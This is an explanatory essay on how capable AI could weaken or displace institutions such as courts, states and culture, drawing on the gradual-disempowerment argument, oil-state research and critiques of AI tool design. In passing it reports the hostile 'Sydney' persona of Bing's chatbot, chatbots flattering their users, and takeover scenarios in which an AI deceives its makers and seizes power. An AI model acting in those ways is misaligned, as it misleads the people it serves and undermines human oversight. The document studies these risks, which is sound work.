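# How capable AI systems could weaken or displace democratic and cultural institutions

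## Institutions, robustness and optimisation

Democratic and cultural institutions are the arrangements by which a society makes and applies its laws, chooses its rulers, reports the news, teaches its young and produces its art. People now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work in many of these institutions. Officials draft decisions with chatbots, students use chatbots to write essays, and readers get news from AI summaries instead of newspapers. Some scholars argue that more capable AI systems could weaken these institutions or take over their work without anyone intending it. Others reply that courts, legislatures, professions and voters have slowed or redirected earlier technologies and can do so again. The dispute draws on political science, economics and law as much as on computer science, and participants sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

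### Institutions and organisations

Economists and sociologists usually distinguish a body such as a court, which everyday speech calls an institution, from the rules it works under. In *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time*, the economist Douglass North (2005) calls institutions the rules of the game and organisations the players. His rules include formal ones such as statutes, informal norms, and the way people enforce both. The players include firms, political parties, legislatures and universities. An institution, then, is the set of shared rules, roles and expectations that governs a field such as law, journalism or education, and an organisation is a particular body that works within it.

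A county court, with its building, budget, judges and clerks, is an organisation, and law is the institution it belongs to. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) uses the same pairing of court and law. Law includes expectations that don't depend on any single court: that a judge will hear both sides and give reasons, and that the loser will either comply or appeal. If the government closes this court, its cases go to the next town and law carries on. The institution can also weaken while the organisation stays intact. This happens if the court keeps its judges and its full list of hearings, but the people who come before it conclude that nobody reads their arguments.

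The distinction matters for AI because organisations buy the tools and usually measure the results. A court administrator can find out that a drafting program saves her clerks four hours a week without learning whether people still accept the judgments. Rules about the tools are limited too because, as North points out, policymakers can change only the formal rules, while results also depend on norms and enforcement. A regulation that requires judges to check every machine-written draft will achieve little in a courthouse where judges usually sign drafts without checking them.

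### Robustness

Robustness is an institution's ability to keep performing its function under pressure. Political scientists more often call this "resilience", and they have developed the idea mainly for whole democracies. *What is democratic resilience?* (Shah and Runey, 2025), an explainer for the intergovernmental body International IDEA, cites a review of 748 academic publications from 1991 to 2022. Fewer than 8 per cent of them elaborated on the term in any meaningful way.

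The German political scientist Wolfgang Merkel has tried to fill the gap. Merkel (2025), in *What is democratic resilience?*, defines it as the capacity of a democratic regime to absorb outside challenges and internal strains, and to adapt to changing conditions, without turning into another kind of regime or damaging its defining norms, functions and institutions. He assembles the concept from four building blocks:

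- Arenas are the settings in which politics takes place. He lists the constitutional powers (government, parliament and courts), the party system, civil society, and the political community, by which he means citizens' sense of belonging together.
- Actors are the people and bodies at work in those settings, from governments and parties to campaign groups and individual citizens.
- Forms are the ways of responding to a shock: resisting, adapting or recovering.
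- Decisions are what the system produces. Here the test is whether politicians look far enough ahead, solve problems, and decide in a way that most citizens regard as fair.

Merkel argues that a well-designed constitution is not enough to protect democracy, because the outcome also depends on who holds office. Merkel's example is the United States in 2025, where higher courts repeatedly ruled against the president's attempts to extend his powers while disciplined majorities in Congress supported him.

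The three forms are resistance, adaptation and recovery. German parties from the centre right to the left resist when they refuse to govern with the right-wing populist AfD. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Germany adapted by amending its infection-protection law in record time, and parliaments in many countries adapted by standing back while governments ruled by decree. Recovery means repairing the damage afterwards. Most democracies restored all fundamental rights once the pandemic had passed, although Merkel thinks it left some Germans and Austrians with a lasting aversion to democratic government. The terms also apply to a single institution. A court resists when it strikes down an unlawful order, adapts when it moves hearings online in an epidemic, and recovers when it reopens the courtroom and clears the backlog.

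Recovery appears to be the hardest. Merkel reports a study of 103 countries by Aurel Croissant and Lars Lott, who found that strong resilience often prevents democratic decline but found no correlation between their indicators of resilience and the progress of re-democratisation. Shah and Runey cite a figure that 90 per cent of the countries that turned back towards democracy between 1994 and 2022 failed to hold the regained level for five years, though they add that for some of these countries it is too early to judge. Both findings concern national regimes, and it is an open question whether a newspaper industry or a school system behaves the same way. If it does, preventing damage will be much easier than undoing it.

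A robust institution is also not necessarily a good one. Shah and Runey report the objection that a system that "bounces back" restores its old injustices.

### Optimisation systems and proxies

An optimisation system searches for whatever scores best on a stated target. It generates options, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats the cycle, often millions of times. A video platform's recommendation system, for example, tries many clips on many viewers and shows more of whatever holds their attention. Developers also train chatbots by optimisation, adjusting the numbers inside the model until its answers score highly on a chosen measure.

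An optimisation target has to be something a computer can measure, and what people want from an institution seldom is. So people pick a measurable substitute, called a proxy. A proxy can work well for years and then stop matching what people want.

In an invented example, a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a month. The ministry wants the right people to receive the right amount promptly, but it judges the office only by the number of claims closed within ten days. At first, caseworkers close 700 claims in time and get 100 decisions wrong. The office then installs a new system and instructs it to raise the number closed in time. That number rises to 950, the best result the office has ever reported, but wrong decisions double to 200.

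Some of the 300 slow claims were slow for good reason, such as a caseworker waiting for a hospital letter or telephoning a claimant who had filled in the wrong box. Refusing such a claim for missing documents closes it on the first day and adds as much to the score as a careful award on the ninth. These refusals do not lower the score, so a system searching for on-time closures will find them without malfunctioning. Speed was a fair sign of good work while staff gained it mainly by being well organised, but it stopped being one when the office began to search for speed alone. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described the pattern in monetary policy.

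A human manager under pressure to meet a bad target might order the same refusals, but some caseworkers would ignore the order or quietly phone the claimant anyway, whereas software applies the shortcut to every file at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that where a social system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

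Adding accuracy to the target helps, but the ministry then has to measure accuracy. It could use the share of decisions that claimants overturn on appeal, though that share also falls when the appeal form becomes harder to find.

### Control, friction and veto players

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two sources of human influence over institutions. Explicit control is deliberate steering, for example by voting, suing or boycotting. Implicit control is the influence people have because an institution cannot run without their work, taxes, attention or obedience. A claimant who takes the benefits office to court exercises explicit control. The office's caseworkers have implicit control because the ministry needs them to turn up and apply the rules, which sets some limit on how harsh the rules can become even if no caseworker complains. Explicit control often depends on implicit control.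 A strike, for example, is deliberate, but it hurts the employer only as long as the employer needs the workers.

Friction is anything that makes a decision slower or harder to carry out, such as review, consent, dissent or litigation. Researchers in public administration study the friction citizens face under names like "sludge", "red tape" and "ordeals". *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) lists these terms in its survey of earlier work.

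Friction can protect people. During the pandemic, administrative courts in several European countries overturned government decrees as disproportionate, which Merkel counts among the successes of the period. Removing friction can also harm people. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a paper on automation in government, discusses an automated system for raising welfare debts, evidently Australia's Robodebt scheme. Its debt notices were presumed correct unless recipients proved otherwise, which was close to impossible for poor people. Ministers heard little of the consequences until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry. The paper argues that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints long before then. Nobody can test this against a manual version of Robodebt, but the mechanism is plausible, since officials who have to answer every complaint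 have a reason to stop causing them.

Yet the claimants in that story suffered from too much friction, because the scheme made it easy for the state to issue a debt and hard for a citizen to dispute one. Milder forms of this imbalance are common. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which considers waiting and similar burdens as a means of governing AI output, concedes that they tend to fall most heavily on people with the fewest resources. Losing an hour is much harder on some people than on others, and the well-off can pay someone to wait for them. A queue is therefore a less fair alternative to a fee than it seems, even though everyone has the same number of hours in a day. One can learn little from the amount of friction in a procedure without knowing who bears it and who can use it.

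A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed before policy can change, and who can therefore block a decision as well as slow it down. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) builds a theory of government on this idea. Its examples include the president, the House and the Senate in the United States, and the parties in a Western European coalition. A caseworker who insists on seeing the hospital letter causes friction but is not a veto player, because the ministry can change the rules without her.

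Another invented example shows why the number of veto players matters. A monthly benefit stands at 500 euros, and each party accepts any change that moves it closer to the amount that party prefers. A party that wants 600 will accept anything between 500 and 700. Its partner wants 550 and will accept anything between 500 and 600, so the two can agree on a rise of up to 100 euros. If a third party that wants 450 joins the coalition, it will accept only a cut, so the benefit stays at 500. Tsebelis calls the set of changes that every veto player would accept the "winset" of the status quo. In his earlier article, *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he argued that the scope for change shrinks as veto players multiply, as their positions move apart and as each becomes more internally united.

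Tsebelis takes no position on whether blocking change is good. It is welcome when civil rights are already established and unwelcome when a small minority controls the government, as in South Africa under apartheid. In Poland, a recent unwelcome case, the illiberal PiS party lost power in 2023, but presidents aligned with it repeatedly used the veto, a constitutional safeguard, to block the new government's laws to repair the constitution.

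Unlike vetoes and reviews, which are in place before a change begins, negative feedback is a reaction, such as protest or regulation, that grows with the change and pushes against it. In the benefits office, more wrong refusals would ordinarily bring more appeals, then newspaper stories, then a question in parliament. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the AI-risk scenarios of gradual decline he examines contain only feedback that makes matters worse, as though the public would do nothing. His historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the rural rioters who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He grants that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. Although they are good evidence that people resist disruptive technology, they are much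 weaker evidence that resistance works.

### Weakening and displacement

An institution can fail people by weakening, meaning it still does its work but less well, or by being displaced, meaning AI takes over its function. These failures call for different evidence.

In the invented benefits office, weakening and displacement could each occur without the other. If the ministry had only threatened to dismiss caseworkers over the ten-day figure, they might have made the same 200 wrong decisions by hand, and the office would have weakened without any displacement. Suppose instead that the ministry replaces the caseworkers with a system that decides 950 claims in 1,000 correctly. Decisions are now better than ever, but nobody in the office can hear a claimant out, make an exception when a rule plainly produces the wrong result or refuse to apply a cruel rule, and the ministry no longer depends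 on anyone's willingness to do the job. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) raises this concern about real disability benefits, where algorithms promise faster and more consistent decisions but risk removing caseworkers' power to respond to claimants' experience. It argues that better algorithms would not solve that problem.

Displacement can also be hard to see from outside. *The Chancellor Trap* compares AI to the secretariat of an old imperial court, which prepared the papers until the ruler was only approving them. An official who signs whatever the system drafts still holds the office and the legal responsibility, but no longer exercises the judgment. How often humans change the result is therefore a better test of displacement than how many of them remain in the procedure.

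Scholars who accept most of these distinctions still disagree about where AI is leading. Kulveit and colleagues hold that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them, and that AI will weaken this dependence. Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, argue that the design of AI tools damages institutions, whatever their makers intend. Others expect institutions and politics to absorb the change or redirect it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect it to spread slowly enough for societies to adjust. Jedlička expects organised resistance to alter its course, possibly through serious social conflict.

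## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

Most warnings about losing control of AI describe a sudden event, in which a system with hidden aims deceives its makers and seizes power. The paper that Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025 describes a slower process that needs neither deception nor a leap in capability. Companies, governments and individuals replace human work with AI because the AI is cheaper or better, and people gradually lose influence over the institutions they live under. The authors make six claims:

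1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want. The authors call them "fairly aligned" with human preferences, and add that they don't mean just or ethical.
2. People keep them that way through explicit and implicit control.
3. As AI takes over human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
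5. Economies, states and cultures influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and may even struggle to stay alive.

In the argument's milder outcome, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but decide less and less. In its extreme outcome, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

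The argument depends mostly on implicit control. Kulveit and colleagues say its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This also makes its importance hard to test.

### What citizens supply to the state

Most governments rely heavily on their citizens for money, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and productive. In an invented example, a government raises 80 of every 100 euros by taxing people's wages and purchases. A policy that ruins a tenth of its taxpayers costs it 8 euros. If AI companies later supply 80 euros and people only 20, the same policy costs it 2 euros. The government has then lost most of its financial reason to avoid harming people, even though it has no new reason to harm them.

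This part of the argument is still a forecast. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century. In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) cite early evidence that unemployment has risen among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI but not among experienced workers. They add that it is too early to say whether mass unemployment will follow.

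A government also needs people to police its streets and fight its wars. It can't treat its soldiers and police too badly, or harm the communities they come from too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to weaken both the threat of overthrow and the power to refuse orders. A government that could predict unrest might also break up protests before they grew large enough to matter, and citizens would lose revolution as a last resort. Governments already use AI for surveillance, but none has replaced most of its police or soldiers with it.

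The legal system ties rulers to citizens because people write, interpret and enforce the law. Officials and judges apply the rules with some discretion, and citizens can use the same rules against the state. AI already drafts contracts and analyses legal documents. If it also drafted statutes and decided cases, human discretion would shrink, and proponents of this argument fear that the law might become alien to the people living under it. Statutes written for machines to process could grow so complex that a citizen would need an AI system to learn what her rights were.

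Governments would have reasons to make all these changes. A state that relied on human soldiers and planners might fall behind its rivals. AI systems can work around the clock, and unlike officials they don't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience, at least as long as the government controls them. The first results might be popular, with less crime and better public services. Elections could continue while politicians increasingly asked AI systems which laws to propose, how to word them and what the existing law said.

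A difficulty for the argument is that institutions do not always treat the people they need well. Slave plantations depended entirely on human labour, and their owners got it by force. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states and economies have done terrible things while depending on people. They claim only that this dependence left people some influence and that systems which failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. This protects people much less than democracy does, and it may have taken generations to work.

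### The evidence from oil states

The argument's main example of a state that already needs its citizens less is the rentier state, which lives on payments from abroad, usually for oil, instead of on taxes. If the argument is right, such states should respond less to their people. Political scientists have tested this for more than two decades.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and tested how well its fuel exports, as a share of national income, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for the earlier score, income per head, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the year. Each extra percentage point of national income from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. For countries such as Angola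 and Kuwait, where the share was around 45 per cent, the difference is about 1.5 points.

Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, while exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument well, because farming employs many people and brings the state little direct income, whereas oil and mining employ few and bring it a lot.

The evidence for the tax link was weaker. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic a year later, and when Ross accounted for this, the apparent effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. But the link with taxes faded away when he used a gap of two or three years. He concluded that people respond to a tax rise straight away or not at all. He also found evidence that oil governments used public spending to reduce pressure for democracy, and weaker evidence that they spent more on their armed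 forces.

Oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. Researchers can address this with a "fixed-effects" model, which essentially compares each country with itself at other times. When Ross tried one, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, applied the method to data going back to 1800 and found no sign that resource wealth holds democracy back.

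Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Only a couple of countries produced much oil before the 1940s, and until about 1970 a handful of international companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or forced better terms on the companies. Using Haber and Menaldo's data and keeping the fixed effects, Andersen and Ross found no clear harm before this change and a strong effect after about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it.

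If this argument is right, income from AI frees a government from depending on its taxpayers only once the government collects that income itself. AI companies that keep their profits, as the oil companies once did, may gain power over the government, but it will still need its taxpayers' money.

Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil's harm to democracy is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and suggest that oil may even have helped some new democracies last. But Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable.

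Much of this research is about why dictatorships survive, but the argument about AI also concerns established democracies, where the oil evidence is weakest. In his 2001 article, Ross estimated how democracy would change in a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. The country would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its income were $800 per person, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000. He saw no harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

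Norway is an imperfect counterexample, though. Its fuel exports came to about 13 per cent of national income in 1995, compared with 46 per cent in Kuwait, so its government could still tax a large economy outside oil. Every oil state has also needed human soldiers, clerks and judges, and AI might one day make it possible to govern without them. The oil research gives some reason to expect that dictatorships with a large income from AI would be harder to remove, but it offers little evidence on whether a rich democracy would stop listening to its voters.

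### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture, which for them includes beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They draw on research that treats culture as a form of evolution, in which ideas compete to be copied. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels spreads because it helps the people who adopt it. Other ideas spread more as parasites do, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. Until now both kinds have needed human hosts, which has limited the damage, since a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. Kulveit and colleagues call this protection far from perfect, noting that ideologies have driven people to genocide.

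AI can now write essays and songs, and recommendation systems already choose much of what people see. The authors expect AI systems to increasingly exchange material with one another too. An idea could then spread partly because machines can easily process and repeat it, regardless of its effect on people. In an extreme case, AI systems could keep a destructive ideology in circulation after it had ruined its human followers.

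The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. According to the paper, the harm was small. People also did much of the copying because they found Sydney fascinating, and AI companies now usually modify their products to suppress such behaviour. The case is some evidence that AI models can preserve a cultural pattern, but it doesn't show that one can thrive without a human audience.

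The authors also worry about speed. Online platforms already test different versions of their content to see which holds attention best. AI could search in the same way for more compelling conspiracy theories or more divisive political stories, and people would have less time to develop what the authors call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness most people have learned towards spam. This concern is closer to present experience than the idea of a culture among machines, since it requires only a system that optimises for attention.

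People could lose control of human culture without it disappearing. The authors compare this milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Some of their artists produce more elaborate traditional work than before and reach wider audiences through digital media, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

### Why other institutions might not help

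Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state won't necessarily restrain the economy, or public opinion the state, because influence between institutions is neutral with respect to human values and can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies likewise have a financial interest in resisting some forms of regulation.

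Neutral influence can also correct a problem. Governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising, for example, and smoking fell in many countries. The conclusion that failures will mostly spread therefore depends on a further premise, that the incentives in the economy, the state and culture all favour replacing people. The authors argue for this premise separately, on the grounds that companies want profit, states want an advantage over other states, and individuals want the help or companionship that AI offers.

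Even a successful correction can shift the burden from one institution to another. Suppose that AI takes over most paid work and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. Everyone has enough to eat, but citizens who used to fund the state now live on its payments. They can no longer pressure the government by withholding taxes or labour, and it can now threaten to cut off their income. Their security then depends on elections and courts, at a time when the state needs its citizens less.

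The authors see the same difficulty elsewhere. A state that protects people from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they may say and read. Giving voters more direct power over the state also gives more power over it to anyone who can manipulate public opinion.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. In many rich democracies they live largely on public payments, yet politicians are still afraid to offend them. People can evidently depend on the state for money without losing their political influence, at least while elections and courts function. But pensioners are a minority, and other people's work pays for their pensions, so their position differs from that of a whole population without work.

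### Conflict and competition

Jedlička objects that such scenarios contain only self-reinforcing feedback and, more broadly, that they leave out conflict and collective action. He directs this criticism at Kulveit and colleagues and at Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms from AI to accumulate until society collapses. He thinks it more plausible that opposing camps will form, with people whose jobs and investments depend on AI on one side and people who have lost work or autonomy to it on the other. Many of those who now stand to lose are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines displaced.

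He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social security, may cope with the shock better than others, and China's Communist Party can directly control how companies use AI. A loss of influence that is "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, would require very different political systems to produce the same outcome.

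People may also act before the most capable systems exist. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out to be wrong because it alarmed enough people.

Kulveit and colleagues treat strikes, boycotts, disobedient soldiers and revolutions as forces that have kept institutions in check, and claim that AI will take away the leverage behind them. The charge that there is only self-reinforcing feedback is therefore too strong for the original paper, though it better fits some later work. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reports a computer simulation in which people's capacity to challenge AI decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35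 with standard safeguards. The three mechanisms in that model all strengthen one another, so the decline follows largely from the assumptions.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Jedlička gives the example of the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed writers. People who resist while institutions depend on them may win laws that last, but if they wait until AI can do the work, a strike will cost the employer little.

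Kulveit and colleagues wrote before this critique, but their argument about competition suggests a reply. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to rivals that hand those decisions to AI. A country that gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence may become weaker than its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues accept that countries could choose differently, but fear that the most powerful economies would then be those whose people had the least control. If protesters won in one country, the AI business might just move to another, unless governments agreed on common limits.

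This reply works only if organisations become more competitive by removing people. In some work they probably will, but a company whose unsupervised AI makes expensive mistakes gains no advantage over its rivals. Competition also leaves some room for choice. European countries have kept costly protections for workers through decades of trade with countries that have fewer. The pressure to remove people would be much greater if AI gave its users a large military advantage, because a state that falls behind in weapons risks its security as well as its economic growth.

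Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt, and that a government that suppresses a revolt may delay change for decades. He also warns against assuming that societies will escape this danger because they escaped earlier ones. His critique gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth and uniform, but much less reason to expect the public to win the conflicts he predicts.

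### Measuring human influence and taxing AI

According to Kulveit and colleagues, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process they describe. They suggest that governments and researchers begin by measuring it. For the economy, they propose tracking AI's share of national income, separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI. For politics, they would track the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces.

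These measures are proxies and can mislead. Long before AI, most people could not follow tax law, and a company can record a decision as human when a manager only signed what the software proposed. The share of public revenue that comes from people's wages and spending would test the argument about the state more directly, and many governments already publish the figures needed to calculate it.

The authors also propose progressive taxes on income from AI, both to give money to people and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Irwin and colleagues describe one such tax in more detail. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. At a tax rate of 10 per cent, a provider that billed a customer 100 euros for tokens would owe the government 10 euros. The tax would apply where the customer is, so countries without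 their own AI companies would also receive revenue. It would cover only final consumers, so businesses would not pay it on AI they use to make other products.

Collecting the tax would be difficult. Only the AI provider can see everything a model generates, so it could under-report the number of tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud-computing companies check the count. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system. Irwin and colleagues concede that how to run reliable outside checks and set standard rates is still unsolved, and that companies could avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers. The United States could also retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services.

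Even if a tax on AI worked, it would not by itself make a government depend on its citizens. It would provide the kind of revenue that Andersen and Ross blame for keeping oil dictatorships in power. Irwin and colleagues cite the rentier state as a reason to pass such a tax before governments lose interest in their citizens' needs, but they don't explain how the tax would preserve that interest. A tax on consumers' use of AI gives the state a reason to want them to have money to spend. But if that money comes from the state, the government is only taking back part of what it paid out.

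Much therefore depends on how governments spend the revenue. They could pay people to stay in jobs that AI could do, such as those in courts or public administration, where they can still question decisions. Sahoo similarly proposes reserving some important decisions for people and accepting the loss of efficiency. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more such limits cost, the stronger the incentive to get around them. A government that no longer needed its human officials could also stop paying them when they became inconvenient, unless voters or courts were still strong enough to prevent it.

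## The argument that the design of AI tools damages institutions

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that grows as AI replaces people, so most of it is still in the future. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI tools already on sale do damage, even in offices where nobody has lost a job. In a 2026 paper in the UC Law Journal, they call these systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". The paper covers chatbots, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and software that makes decisions automatically.

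Hartzog and Silbey write that AI takes its toll "when used according to its design". They are more worried about a judge who uses an approved product exactly as the supplier intended than about a lawyer who files a brief full of cases invented by a chatbot. The lawyer has misused the chatbot, and a court can punish him for it.

### What a design invites

The argument relies on the idea of an affordance, a property of an object that suggests how people can or should use it. A coffee mug, for example, suggests lifting it to the mouth. Affordances make some uses easy and others awkward, but they usually don't force people to use the object in a particular way.

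Suppose a court buys a program that opens each case with a finished draft judgment and an "approve" button. The judge can delete the draft and start again, but late in the afternoon, with twelve cases left, she will probably press the button. A program that opened with each side's arguments and an empty page would encourage her to write the judgment herself.

If the design of AI tools damages institutions, better design might solve the problem. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry who admired Hartzog and Silbey's paper, points out in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that the paper's criticism applies to current approaches and not to every possible AI. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson propose that public bodies use AI only where people remain accountable and can check that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey discuss this proposal but doubt that such safeguards would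 survive in workplaces under pressure to save money or finish quickly. They may be right, but their objection puts much of the blame on that pressure, which often existed before the workplace adopted AI.

### Three charges, applied to a court

Hartzog and Silbey charge that AI tools erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people.

Expertise begins to suffer when an AI tool answers so quickly and confidently that staff hand it tasks that used to take skill. In a court, a clerk who once spent two days reading precedents might now spend an hour editing the tool's draft. She gets less practice, and the court has less reason to train a successor. Institutions keep their know-how partly because each new person in a job learns from the last one and adapts what they learn. After some years, the court would depend on a system trained on old judgments, with few people left who could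 tell when it was wrong or when the law ought to change.

Decision-making suffers when a tool supplies a result without an explanation that anyone can challenge. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who gives a defendant convicted of fraud a far harsher sentence than the prosecutor recommended. She explains that her AI system has calculated the best sentence, balancing deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and incapacitation in a way that is reliable but unknowable. The defendant has nothing to argue against, and an appeal court has no reasoning to check. The next defendant can't predict whether the court will treat him the same way. When a court gives reasons, people who lose a case can see that it applied a rule it would also apply to others, and without those reasons the sentence looks like an arbitrary use of power.

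In this example, people still make the important choices, but those people are now the system's designers. Hartzog and Silbey credit the legal scholar Ari Waldman with the observation that AI moves judgement "upstream" in this way. The court also loses staff who might object. As an example of someone who did object, Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a computer error.

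The argument that AI isolates people starts from chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. A judge who asks a chatbot to check her reasoning, for example, avoids a colleague who might disagree with it. Hartzog and Silbey argue that people who get less practice at handling disagreement become less willing to respect one another and follow shared rules. They do not develop this argument for courts, and their evidence comes mostly from workplaces and civic life. They cite a survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of those who had received it, 54 per cent thought the sender less creative and 42 per cent less trustworthy. They might have thought the same of a colleague who sent bad work done without AI.

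The sentencing example fits an opaque scoring system better than a chatbot, which can write detailed reasons for almost any sentence. The danger with a chatbot is that those reasons may read well but have had no part in the decision. That would be harder to detect than missing reasons, because the judgment would look like any other.

### Compared with what?

In *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"* (January 2026), Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI-assisted institutions with. He thinks they have in mind institutions as they ought to be, with open deliberation and a shared purpose. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", but Perlman wants them to examine how bad the existing problems are and when AI might reduce them.

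Legal help is his clearest case. A chatbot that makes a few mistakes when explaining a tenant's rights is worse than a competent lawyer, but a tenant who receives an eviction notice and can't afford a lawyer would otherwise have no help at all. Many Americans are in her position. The federal judge Stephanos Bibas cites surveys in an essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum in which nearly 30 per cent of legal needs go unmet. He adds that in most other countries many such people get help from paraprofessionals, who aren't fully qualified lawyers, but American rules forbid this. It is therefore fair to compare the chatbot with no help for the tenant today, but a legislature could also compare it with a paraprofessional.

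Some also dispute that a chatbot is better than nothing. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* restates an earlier argument that there is little evidence that legal technology helps people. Even if a chatbot helps the tenant, it may burden the court. Arbel (2025) warns that courts may respond to litigants' use of AI by narrowing rights and tightening procedures, so that people who finally reach a court have less to gain there. Arbel proposes that the legal system use AI to expand its own capacity, which is nearly the opposite of what Hartzog and Silbey recommend.

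Perlman's comparison works less well for tools that judges use. The defendant in the sentencing example already has a judge who could explain her decision, so an opaque system takes away an explanation he could have had. Still, Hartzog and Silbey's picture of courts is somewhat idealised. They list juries among the structures that protect the rule of law, yet American criminal juries normally give no reasons for their verdicts. People evidently accept some unexplained decisions if they trust whoever makes them.

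### A decline that began before AI

The legal scholar Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for the online journal Jotwell in April 2026. He is sympathetic to Hartzog and Silbey and considers Perlman's question "somewhat beside the point". But he argues that the habits Hartzog and Silbey fear losing, such as respect for roles and hierarchy, were already disappearing, and he calls AI an "accelerant" of that decline. His main example is the revolt of *New York Times* reporters against the paper's opinion editor, James Bennet, in 2020. The news and opinion departments were supposed to be separate, but the publisher gave in to the reporters. Others might see the protest as journalists defending their paper's standards.

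The argument is hard to prove. If public trust in a court falls after the court adopts AI, it might have fallen anyway, and only a comparison with similar courts that did not adopt AI could show whether AI contributed. Hartzog and Silbey accept in a footnote that removing AI would not necessarily repair institutions.

In *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) argue that AI continues an earlier decline, in which institutions stopped giving people a clear sense of their public roles and responsibilities. In their account, language models learn from text, much of it commercial or from social media, in which these roles are only weakly present. When people ask the models for guidance, the answers treat public questions as private choices, which furthers the decline.

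To test part of this, they gave a model 100 everyday situations, such as a neighbour grieving, in two versions that differed by a single word, for example "communal" or "independent". They used the difference in the model's internal activity to build a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (communal), then measured where 35 new situations fell when neither word appeared. Llama-2-13b-chat, a 2023 model, averaged −0.047, slightly past the independent end. But on a similar scale from "independent" to "accountable", it scored 0.810. The pattern was similar in two other small, older models.

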